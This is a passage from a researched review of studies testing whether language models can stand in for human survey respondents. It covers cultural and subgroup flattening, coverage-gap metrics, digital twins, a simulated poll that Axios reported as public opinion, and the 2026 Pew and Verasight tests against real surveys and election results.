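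*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Four models predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey 14 to 22 percentage points less accurately than a simple lookup by demographic group.

### Larger models and local languages

Wang tested two small models from 2024, with all prompts in English. A larger model, or prompts in a local language, might give better results. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a different task. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, were in ten situations. The models had to estimate each society's average rating.

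The models' estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the real ratings did. For a given behaviour and situation, the correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. These figures are not directly comparable with Wang's, because the questions and countries differ and the models were forecasting averages instead of answering as individual people. But newer and larger models clearly still make societies look too similar. Most of the people surveyed were students, which might have disadvantaged the models, but asking GPT-5 about students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

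In a test with 16 societies, using the local language raised the average correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. The models still made the societies too similar. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

All four models made smaller errors for more developed societies. Most of this pattern, and for some models all of it, disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues accounted for the fact that these societies also had more typical norms and distinguished more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, which makes their ratings easier to estimate. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that a shortage of training text from poorer societies causes the larger errors there, though such a shortage may still matter.

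### Groups within Singapore

A model that matches a country's views on average may still match some of its people better than others. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the default answers of ten commercial models with those of 50,116 people in the same European survey that Wang used. The models' answers were closer to those of richer people, better-educated people and Western Europeans. Country alone and a set of 15 personal characteristics were about equally accurate at predicting how closely a person's answers matched the models', and combining the two was considerably more accurate than using either alone.

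In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models with groups within one country. They used 214 World Values Survey questions that 2,012 people in Singapore had answered, and told models to be "a typical Singaporean" of a certain age, sex, ethnicity or religion, or a combination of two of these. A model scored a point for choosing the group's most common answer, which GPT-4.1 did 57.4% of the time. The table shows averages for seven smaller open models.

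| Group | People surveyed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malay, aged 35–44 | 41 | 38.1% |
| Indian, aged 35–44 | 51 | 40.7% |
| Chinese, aged 35–44 | 271 | 44.8% |
| Chinese, aged 16–24 | 113 | 48.9% |
| Malay Muslim | 227 | 44.0% |
| Chinese Buddhist | 517 | 44.4% |
| Chinese Protestant | 327 | 49.4% |

The researchers conclude that the models imitate young, male, Chinese and Christian personas best and do worse with Malays, Indians and older people. The table broadly supports this, but ethnicity is only part of the pattern. Chinese Buddhists belong to the majority ethnic group and were the largest group by ethnicity and religion, yet the models did about as badly with them as with Malay Muslims.

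Some of the gap for the smallest groups may also come from sampling error in the survey. Suppose 45% of a group really prefer one answer and 35% another. A random sample of 41 people would put the wrong answer first roughly a quarter of the time, and a sample of 271 about one time in 30. The researchers found that the most common answer did not lead by less in smaller groups, but the same lead is less reliable with fewer people, so this does not rule out the problem. Sampling error matters much less for the three religious groups in the table, which are all fairly large.

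Tan and colleagues then trained the seven models on the most common answers of 50 groups and tested them on 48 combinations they had not seen, such as Malays aged 35 to 44. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on average. However, the test overlapped with the training data, because the same people had already been counted among the Malays and among the 35-to-44-year-olds. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups grew when measured by how far wrong answers were from the right ones, even though the training set had equal numbers of examples from each group.

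### What people say about a country

The text a model is trained on about a country includes what its residents write, what outsiders write about them, and published survey results. These sources often agree, so a correct ranking of countries does not show which ones the model used. Wang acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate accurate knowledge of a country from a stereotype. People also have trouble telling the two apart when they judge national character. Wang cites a 2005 study of 49 cultures in which people's ratings of a nation's character agreed with each other but did not match the average personality its members reported.

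The difference should show up on subjects that people seldom write about. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, the models distinguished societies best on kissing and flirting, and poorly on talking and reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often people considered the behaviour vulgar. The researchers suggest that people may discuss cultural differences about vulgarity more openly. A travel guide, for example, might warn visitors about kissing in public but would probably not mention reading a newspaper.

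*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) reports a similar result when GPT-5.4 simulated the 2,012 Singaporeans. Over 27 questions, the simulated answers had on average only about 23% of the spread of the real ones. The exception was homosexuality, which the paper describes as Singapore's one live moral divide. On that topic, the simulation kept 66% to 70% of the spread. Every simulated person agreed that immigration offers people from poor countries a better living, while real Singaporeans were divided.

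Wang sees the same pattern in Europe. Qwen ranked countries well on trust in the police, parliament and the courts, which people write about a lot, and badly on residents' own health, income and sense of safety after dark. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the questions on health, income and safety all had reversed numbering.

Even the models' American default may come more from descriptions of Americans than from Americans' own answers. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the name of the society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the United States came second for the fourth. But when the same ratings were compared with people's actual answers in the 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness, depending on the model.

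## Kinds of people missing from simulated samples

Text about a country mixes residents' own words with outsiders' descriptions, as does text about women, blind people or any other group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests how this affects simulated respondents. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025, but the four models it tested date from mid-2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored.

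The researchers chose 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability, such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. They recruited 3,200 people. For each identity, 100 members answered open-ended questions as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Each model was also prompted to answer as a person with each identity, and wrote 100 answers per question.

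### Outsiders' descriptions and flattened groups

Web text is rarely labeled with its author's race or gender. When a page mentions "a blind person" or "a White man", the writer may well be outside that group, so a model told to answer as a member may be drawing on outsiders' ideas of the group. Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal. They used six measures of similarity to check whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or to outsiders' imitations of members.

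One question asked what it is like to have the identity in American society today. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the effect was weaker for White people but appeared for women and Generation Z. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

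It is hard to say how large this effect is. Members and outsiders often gave similar answers, so a model could be closer to the outsiders by only a small margin. Some outsiders may also have had a chatbot write their answers. One of the researchers read a subset and judged that AI had probably written 6 of the 100 imitations of non-binary people and 2 of the 100 answers from non-binary people themselves. A few such answers could affect the two measures based on the closest match, but should affect the other four much less.

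The evidence for flattening is stronger. The models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure and for nearly every group, much as Bisbee and colleagues found with ChatGPT's ratings. A hundred answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five positions on a scale. People placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models', which makes the comparison slightly uneven, but measures taken directly from the text gave the same result. When describing life as a non-binary person, the models often mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while one human participant explained that it was "a bit complicated" and mentioned using both "he" and "they".

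Wang and colleagues tried several remedies. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man" usually brought the simulated answers closer to those of real Black men and women, probably because names often appear beside what people write. Names helped less with White personas, and a name cannot show that somebody is blind. Raising GPT-4's randomness made its text incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's. For brainstorming, where the answers don't need to match a real group's, personas based on hobbies or even star signs produced at least as much variety as those based on race or gender.

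The researchers expected newer models to have the same problems as long as developers trained them in the same way. At least one of those problems, flattening, has persisted. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play respondents to an American survey. Within each party, the spread of its answers was 41% of the spread among real respondents.

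### Treating each respondent as a point

A simulated sample can have the right spread of answers to every question and still contain the wrong kinds of people. Suppose a city asks five residents whether they support a congestion fee, car-free Sundays and fewer parking spaces, and a researcher simulates five more.

| | Real residents (fee / Sundays / parking) | Simulated residents (fee / Sundays / parking) |
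|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes / yes / yes | yes / no / no |
| 2 | yes / yes / no | yes / no / no |
| 3 | no / no / no | no / yes / no |
| 4 | no / no / no | no / yes / no |
| 5 | no / no / no | no / no / yes |
| Total in favour | 2 / 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 1 |

The totals are identical, but no simulated resident gives the same three answers as any real one. In the real city, two people want both the fee and car-free Sundays, and three want nothing to change, while everyone in the simulated city wants exactly one measure.

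*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) proposes a way to detect this. It treats each respondent as a point whose position depends on all of that person's answers. In this example, the distance between two people is the share of questions they answer differently. Real resident 1 is 1/3 from the nearest other real resident but 2/3 from the nearest simulated one. The other four real residents are each 1/3 from a simulated resident and at most 1/3 from another real one.

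The respondent coverage gap compares these distances:

$$\text{coverage gap}=\frac{d_{95}(\text{real person to nearest simulated person})}{d_{95}(\text{real person to nearest other real person})}$$

Here $d_{95}$ is the distance within which 95% of real people have their nearest match. It reflects how well the sample covers unusual people without depending entirely on the most unusual one. With only five people, we can use the largest distance instead, so the gap is $(2/3)/(1/3)=2$. A gap of 1 means the simulated people are as close to real people as a second sample of real people would be.

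Kumagae and Kaneko applied this to 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES). For questions with ordered answers, they counted nearby answers as less different than opposite ones. They compared people within groups that shared up to eight traits, such as women in their thirties, and generated 100 simulated respondents per group. The models answered one question at a time, with access to up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers.

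The researchers also generated respondents with three simple statistical methods. One drew each answer independently from the real totals, so it ignored every link between questions. Another assumed that each group contained two types of people and drew answers from the totals for each type. The third, a Gaussian copula, used the real totals plus an estimate of how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated.

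| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Two types of people | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Independent draws from real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models after correcting their totals | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

A score of 1.28 means that the 95th-percentile distance to a simulated person is 28% longer than the distance to another real person. All six models did worse than independent draws, a poor result for a method meant to imitate whole people. Much of the difference arose because the independent draws had the correct totals and the models did not. When Kumagae and Kaneko changed just enough of the models' answers to match the real totals, all six did better than independent draws. The models therefore capture something about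 how opinions combine, but less than the copula does.

Even with the copula, a simulated sample can miss some kinds of people, because pairs of answers do not determine how all of a person's answers combine. Suppose a quarter of a town wants all three traffic measures, and the other three quarters each want a different single measure. In a simulated town, a quarter wants none of the measures, and the other three quarters each want a different pair. In both towns, 50% of residents want each measure and 25% want both measures in any given pair, but no combination of three answers occurs in both towns.

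Other common checks can miss the problem. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses a correlation score that compares how groups' average answers vary together. Independent draws scored 0.994 on it for the World Values Survey, almost the same as the 0.995 for two halves of the real sample. Shuffling each question's answers within each group would not change the score, even though hardly any respondent would keep their own set of opinions.

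The coverage gap weights every question equally and does not show who is missing. Real surveys also include people who answer carelessly, and a simulation could score worse for leaving them out.

### Too many typical people, or people who do not exist

To find out how the models were failing, Kumagae and Kaneko reversed the comparison. They measured the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one, then divided it by the same distance between real people as before. If this reverse ratio is below 1 while the coverage gap is above 1, the simulated people cluster around typical respondents and miss unusual ones, which the researchers call contraction. A reverse ratio above 1 means the model has produced people unlike anyone in the real sample.

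Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite contracted on both surveys. Their respondents often matched typical people well. At the median distance, instead of the 95th percentile, these models beat independent draws in five of six comparisons. The other three models drifted on ANES, with reverse ratios of 1.14 to 1.21, but not on the World Values Survey. ANES has many questions about parties and candidates, and a person's answers to them usually fit together closely, so models may produce an implausible voter more easily than an implausible set of social values.

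The main tests used small or inexpensive models. For some of the groups, Kumagae and Kaneko also tried stronger models and more reasoning before each answer. The results for ANES were as follows.

| Source of respondents | Coverage gap | Reverse ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, no reasoning | 1.39 | 1.19 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, high reasoning | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.26 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.36 | 0.88 |
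| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.25 | 0.76 |
| Independent draws | 1.27 | 1.11 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.09 | 0.99 |

Stronger models and more reasoning narrowed the gap here to about the level of independent draws. On the World Values Survey, GPT-5.4 also improved on its smaller version, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly worse than Flash-Lite. The stronger models produced fewer implausible people, but partly because they contracted more, staying closer to typical people.

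Giving the models all of a simulated person's earlier answers, instead of up to three, narrowed the gap in all 12 tests. The smallest gaps were 1.11 on the World Values Survey and 1.16 on ANES, still larger than the copula's 1.04 and 1.09 on the same groups. Simulating more people also helped, since a larger sample is more likely to include somebody similar to any given person. But with 10,000 respondents per group instead of 100, the three models tested at that size had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws had reached 1.00.

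### Whether the comparison is fair

Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the statistical methods to the same people they used for scoring, while the language models had no access to those people's answers. To check how much this mattered, they repeated the comparison in groups of at least 200, fitting each statistical method to 100 people and scoring it against 100 others. The copula's score on the World Values Survey rose from 1.05 to 1.09, still better than the best language model's 1.19. On ANES, the copula scored 1.11, and only Llama 3.3 matched any of the three statistical methods, tying with independent draws at 1.27. Using the same people twice therefore explains little of the statistical methods' advantage.

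Fitting a model to the same people it was tested on made a much bigger difference in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which scored how closely the statistics of simulated samples matched those of 263 real people. A copula scored 0.927 when fitted to those same people and 0.824 when fitted to others, where higher is better. The best language model scored 0.813, and its difference from the second copula score was within the margin of error. The language model also had an advantage because it was the best of many tried. Its score is consistent with the coverage gap, since a sample can have realistic overall statistics without including every kind of person.

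The comparison is also unfair in a more basic way that refitting cannot fix, because a copula needs real answers to the same questions. A researcher without those answers cannot use one, but it is still a useful yardstick. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) argues that a language model that cannot beat a copula on these statistics does no better than the correlations in the human data alone. A copula can also be a practical alternative for anyone who wants to enlarge a small survey with simulated respondents. In Kumagae and Kaneko's repeat, answers from 100 people per group were enough for the copula to beat every language model.

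### Why mixed opinions disappear

Some kinds of people seem to be missing from simulated samples largely because models rely too heavily on the details in a persona prompt. *Answering the persona, not the person* tested this with 14,000 Europeans, using 31 details about each person to simulate answers to 15 questions. The details explained 19% of the variation in people's real answers, but in the simulated answers they accounted for variation equal to 62% of the real total for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. People with the same profile often disagree, but both models gave roughly the answer expected of a typical person with that profile and lost most of that disagreement.

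In American surveys, party is the detail that models most clearly overuse. Bang and colleagues found that opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate change and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in simulated samples as in real ones. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest figure, but it answered all the questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. The researchers compare the simulated public to "a population of ideologues". Political scientists have known since the 1960s that most real voters are less consistent and form many of their opinions issue by issue.

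Telling the model to avoid stereotypes, giving each persona a life story or raising the randomness all weakened these correlations, but mainly by making the answers erratic. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, they switched sides 8% of the time. With these changes, people simulated by Alibaba's Qwen model switched 15% to 18% of the time. A simulated conservative who supports climate regulation is therefore more likely than a real one to oppose it when asked again.

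Bang and colleagues therefore gave each simulated person lasting quirks, such as little interest in politics or being "noticeably more liberal" than others in their party on one issue. In all six tests with open models, this method produced the most realistic correlations of any method whose answers were about as stable as people's. Its errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people. The method assigns the quirks at random, so it can restore roughly the right amount of disagreement within a party without reflecting which disagreements are common. The researchers say that a simulated public cannot replace a survey.

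### Minorities within minorities

Simulated respondents are most tempting for groups that surveys barely reach. A model can produce a thousand simulated Black Republicans in minutes, while a typical wave of Pew's panel includes about 30 real ones (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026, *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*). Even if those 30 were a simple random sample, the margin of error for a question that splits them evenly would be about 18 percentage points.

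Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked whether models use both parts of such a description by comparing eight models with 15 waves of Pew data. Among real people, the effects of two traits roughly add up. Suppose a policy has the support of 50% of the public, 60% of Black Americans and 30% of Republicans. Support is then 10 points higher among Black Americans than among the public and 20 points lower among Republicans, so one would expect about 40% support among Black Republicans. A model that ignores race would predict 30%.

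The researchers looked for this pattern in the models' errors. Each model makes characteristic mistakes about Black people and others about Republicans, so if it used both traits, its answers for Black Republicans should show both kinds of mistake. In 75% to 81% of cases (78% for GPT-4o-mini), the mistakes from one trait alone matched the model's answers better than the two combined. Because of random variation, a model that combined the traits perfectly would have scored about 40% on this test, and one that always dropped a trait would have scored 84%, so GPT-4o-mini was much closer to dropping one.

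The models tended to drop race and religion, although these traits had, on average, the strongest links with real opinions. Telling two of the models to consider both traits did not help. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did no better than the older models, though the researchers tested them on only two waves.

These results also suggest a way to estimate small groups' opinions without a language model. To estimate the views of Black Republicans, a pollster could take the real figures for Black Americans and for Republicans and add the two differences, as in the example. This would give only a rough guide, since the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions in American surveys from 2017 to 2021, and some groups will be exceptions.

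Simulated results for subgroups may be inconsistent with those for the larger group. In a survey, the figure for women is always the weighted average of the figures for younger and older women. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* found that simulated opinions often fail this check. A researcher can therefore get two different figures for women, depending on whether the persona prompts mention age.

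### Coalitions and totals

Missing combinations matter whenever a decision depends on the same people holding several views. If a share $a$ of voters supports one proposal and a share $b$ supports another, the share supporting both can be anywhere in this range:

$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;\text{both}\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

If 60% of a city's voters support a congestion fee and 55% support higher bus spending, between 15% and 55% could support both. A campaign that wants to combine the two in one proposal needs to know the actual share, and a simulated sample that matches both totals exactly could still get it wrong by up to 40 points. If the simulated voters follow party lines too closely, the sample will probably underestimate the size of coalitions that cross them.

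Companies face a similar problem when they use simulated customers to decide whom to target. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested whether four models could identify which of several groups scored highest on a survey question. The models exaggerated the differences between groups by a factor of two to four and picked the wrong group in at least half of the cases. In up to 41% of cases on World Values Survey questions, their answers also showed differences that did not exist among real people.

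Totals are enough when the decision depends on one number, such as how many people support the congestion fee. A simulated sample could estimate that number well even if none of its residents resembled anyone in the city. However, the models in Kumagae and Kaneko's study often got totals wrong before the researchers corrected them. Combinations also matter little when a researcher is only checking a draft questionnaire for confusing wording.

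Many decisions fall in between, because both the total and the effect on particular groups matter. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends choosing those groups before the test, based on the decision, and reporting the result for the worst-matched group alongside the average. For a congestion fee, one such group might be night-shift workers who drive because the buses have stopped. The researcher would also need to compare the spread of their real and simulated answers, since a simulation could get their average right while leaving out those who support the fee.

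## Simulated polls in the news and the 2026 tests against real surveys

In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, a company that simulates survey respondents with AI, so no person had answered a question. Axios did not mention this at first and later corrected the story. By late November, Pew Research Center and the polling company Verasight had each published a test of simulated respondents against real ones.

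### A simulated poll reported as public opinion

Aaru's client was Heartland Forward, a policy organisation in Arkansas that was starting a campaign to halve the US maternal death rate within five years. In a press release of 19 March, Heartland Forward (2026) announced that Americans were "united on maternal health". Near the end of the release, it noted that Aaru had used a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults". The phrase disclosed the simulation, but a reader could easily take it to mean that adults had answered a survey.

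Axios published its story the same day, based on an interview with Olivia Walton, the founder of Heartland Forward's maternal health centre. Axios later corrected the story, *Olivia Walton* (2026), to describe Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm", and added an editor's note about the change. But the sentence still reports that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses", leaving readers to infer that these people were simulated.

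The majority was narrow. Heartland Forward's summary of the results, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), puts trust in physicians at 52.6% and in nurses at 52.1%. These figures are for physicians and nurses in general, not people's own.

On 31 March Axios ran another story about the campaign, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026). It repeated the simulated result that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue. The story credited Heartland Forward but did not mention Aaru or simulation.

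Some of the results would be strange even with a clear label. According to the press release, nearly 60% of Americans report complications in pregnancy or childbirth, either their own or those of someone close to them. Simulated respondents have no such experiences, so the figure is an estimate of how many people would report them. The summary also gives 43.6% as the share of people who understand that the US has a higher maternal death rate than similar countries. That fact very likely appears many times in a language model's training data, and the model has to estimate how many people don't know it.

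In July the same campaign commissioned a survey of real people. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that it covered 1,001 registered voters between 12 and 16 July, with a margin of error of 3 points. Of them, 77% thought maternal health in America needed to improve, and 86% did after receiving information about it. The 86% is close to Aaru's 88% but does not confirm it, because the question was different, the survey covered only registered voters, and they had just received facts chosen for the poll.

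### Measuring opinion and forecasting it

An essay in The New York Times in April made the Axios story widely known. Weatherby and Recht (2026), in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, objected that "no people were involved in the creation of these opinions". Tangermann, in *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, quotes their view that polling data has value only "insofar as it summarizes the beliefs and opinions of actual humans". Weatherby and Recht also warned that simulated polls could influence public opinion instead of reporting it.

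This objection would still apply if models improved. If a model estimates support for a policy at 40% and a survey then finds 40%, the model made a good guess, but people know that only because somebody did the survey.

Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the point in October in *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026), which distinguishes measurements from forecasts. A forecast predicts something that has not happened yet, such as how many votes a candidate will receive. A measurement has to be tied to something that already exists, such as the share of people who would vote for that candidate today. Recht sees nothing wrong with forecasting an election without talking to anyone, and many experts do so using economic growth and the president's approval rating. He also calls language models "excellent" at prediction, citing new work by Eva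 Vivalt in which the models predicted the results of randomised trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy.

Suppose 40% of residents support the congestion fee from the first section, and then a newspaper reveals that the city wasted the money from its last transport tax. Support falls to 25%. A survey the following week would pick up the fall, even if nobody had expected it, because it collects new information from residents. A language model would pick it up only if somebody gave it the news and it correctly estimated how angry people were.

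Surveys also rely partly on models, because pollsters cannot get perfectly random samples and have to correct for who failed to respond. Recht suggests that pollsters could probably drop the interviews and still forecast elections well. But a pollster's model only adjusts answers that people gave, and those answers, unlike simulated ones, can prove the model's assumptions wrong.

Despite this distinction, simulated polls could be useful, since a cheap forecast of a survey's results could be good enough for many decisions if it were reliable. Companies such as Aaru and Simile promote their simulated polls as fast and cheap. Tangermann, drawing on Weatherby and Recht, reports that such companies are raising hundreds of millions of dollars and that their partners include Gallup, the polling organisation, and Stanford University.

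Heartland Forward's summary also favours Aaru's method because it simulates thousands of individuals from real demographic and behavioural data, whereas a traditional poll reaches a small sample. The simulation let Heartland Forward report on 15 segments of the population, including groups defined by race, insurance and education. Interviewing that many groups would be expensive, because a pollster needs about 600 people from each one for a margin of error of 4 points. The summary also describes the method as free of bias, respondent fatigue and interviewer effects.

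Simulated respondents do not get tired, but Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that changing the order of the facts a model was given about each respondent could change the overall result by ten points or more. The wording was identical, and a researcher would have no reason to prefer one order to another. Their simulations also did much worse with less common groups, such as Black Republicans, which considerably weakens the case for using simulations for their reach.

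### Digital twins built from interviews

The best results for simulated respondents come from studies that begin by questioning real people at length. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recorded long interviews with about 1,000 Americans. They gave a language model each person's transcript and had it answer survey questions as that person. A simulated respondent built from one real person's answers is called a digital twin.

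The interviewees answered the survey themselves and then answered it again two weeks later. People do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers did not expect a twin to match them every time. They divided the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{share of answers the twin gets right}}{\text{share of answers the person repeats}}$$

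The twins scored between 82% and 86%, depending on the information they were built from. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) shows how to read such a score. It built twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. On questions held back for testing, the twins gave the right answer 72% of the time, and their normalised accuracy was 88%. This implies that people repeated about 82% of their own answers, since $0.72/0.82$ is about 0.88. On 100 questions, a typical twin would therefore get 28 wrong, though a score of 88% might suggest only 12.

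A high score also requires little knowledge of the individual when most people give the same answer. If always choosing the most popular answer were right 60% of the time, that method would have a normalised accuracy of 73%, given the same consistency of 82%, without using any personal information. The twins' 88% would then be an improvement of 15 percentage points.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of answering "yes" each time they are asked a question. The chance that they give the same answer twice is $0.8^2+0.2^2$, or 68%. A twin that always answers "yes" matches them 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is $0.80/0.68$, or 118%. The score is a reasonable way to allow for people's inconsistency, but because 100% is not its maximum, a score of 85% does not mean that a twin is 85% of the way to perfect prediction.

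For a poll, the direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Suppose 1,000 people are evenly split on a yes-or-no question and their twins are wrong about 280 of them, so the accuracy for individuals is 72%. If half of those errors turn a "yes" into a "no" and half do the opposite, the simulated share answering "yes" is still 50%. If all 280 turn a "no" into a "yes", it is 78%.

Twins can also do well on single answers but miss how people respond to a change. The twins in the second study reproduced only about half of the experimental effects the researchers tested, such as differences between people who saw different versions of a question. This seriously limits their use for testing messages. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, September 2026) describes a newer study that found digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they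 are modelled on.

Even perfect twins would not replace surveys, because someone still has to find 1,000 suitable people and question each of them at length. If those people are a random sample, results from their twins have a margin of error of about 3 points, and if the people who agreed to take part are unrepresentative, the twins will be too. The method lets pollsters ask an existing group of volunteers more questions without contacting them again. That could be valuable, since pollsters often think of a good question after the survey has ended. But the twins are based only on what people said in the interview, so they don't reflect later changes such as losing a job or switching parties.

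### Pew's test

Pew published its own test, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), on 30 September 2026. The researchers created digital twins and compared simulated surveys with high-quality polls of people. They used more than one AI model to see how the choice of model affected the results, and published their prompts and the full list of profile details. They also tested topical questions and looked at how simulated respondents expressed certainty and factual knowledge.

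Pew's researchers concluded that simulated surveys estimated the public mood poorly. Errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A total can hide such errors, as in the congestion fee example. A chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

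Both faults can arise when a model gives every member of a group that group's most likely answer. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a proposal. The model would show all of the first group supporting it and none of the second, widening the gap from 20 points to 100. On a question where 70% of both groups say "yes", it would show everyone saying "yes". Real simulations are seldom this extreme, but Bisbee and colleagues found a milder version in the hostile partisans ChatGPT simulated, and other researchers have found it in newer models.

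Pew has a stake in this question because interviewing people is its business. In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026), published two days before the test, it promised that real people would answer its surveys and that it would not use AI to model public opinion. *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*, from the survey organisation NORC, takes a similar position. It helps that Pew published its prompts, because a company that believes Pew used its models badly can rerun the test with better prompts.

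Recht liked Pew's study but asked which answers were right, the simulated ones or the online panel's. The question is fair, because only about 3% of the people Pew tries to recruit answer a given survey, and Pew itself warns that automated respondents can contaminate real online surveys. Still, the faults Pew found in the simulated answers are hard to blame on its panel. For the near-unanimous answers to be correct, many real people would have to be reporting disagreement that does not exist.

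### Fourteen Senate races

An election avoids Recht's problem because officials count the votes. It is also a favourable test for simulated respondents, since party predicts most votes and models have been trained on a lot of text about how different kinds of Americans vote.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) describes a test on 14 competitive races in the November midterms. The company fixed its forecasts five weeks before election day, so the model could not have had access to the results. Many earlier tests lacked this protection. Argyle and colleagues, for instance, tested GPT-3 on two elections held before its training ended.

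Verasight started with a table of 21 million combinations of traits and an estimate of how common each one is. It adjusted the table to match the results of the 2024 election and Pew's 2026 figures for how many Americans identify with each party. It then drew 1,000 personas for each state and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimate the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. A persona with a 70% chance of voting Democratic counted as 0.7 of a Democratic vote.

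Verasight compared its forecasts with polling averages from the same date. The errors below are for the margin between the two main candidates, in percentage points. They are based on preliminary results from 5 November.

| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Typical error after removing that lean | 6.0 | 5.1 |
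| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error, which squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count more. An error of 8.3 points on the margin is about 4 points on each candidate's share. The third row is not in Verasight's summary but follows from the first two, because the squared error is the squared average lean plus the squared variation around it:

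$$8.3^2\approx5.7^2+6.0^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 6.4^2\approx3.8^2+5.1^2$$

About two-thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the simulation's stronger Republican lean. One possible cause is that the personas were built using the 2024 results. If some voters had moved towards the Democrats since then, a model that relied mainly on how each kind of person voted in 2024 would miss part of the change. Verasight found the largest errors among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Party and past votes are least informative for these groups, and GPT-3 was also less accurate for independents in 2020.

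The result favours the polls, but 14 races are too few to show by how much. The races were also not independent tests, since a national swing moves most of them in the same direction. The two methods differed by one race in how many winners they called correctly. An optimist could reasonably reply that a simulation costing almost nothing came within two points of averages built from many expensive surveys.

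That reply gives the language model more credit than the evidence supports. The simulation already contained the 2024 results and Pew's new survey data on party identification. A forecaster could have used the same information without a language model, for example by adding an estimate of the national swing to each state's 2024 margin. To show that the simulated voters add anything, a company would have to beat both the polls and that kind of forecast.

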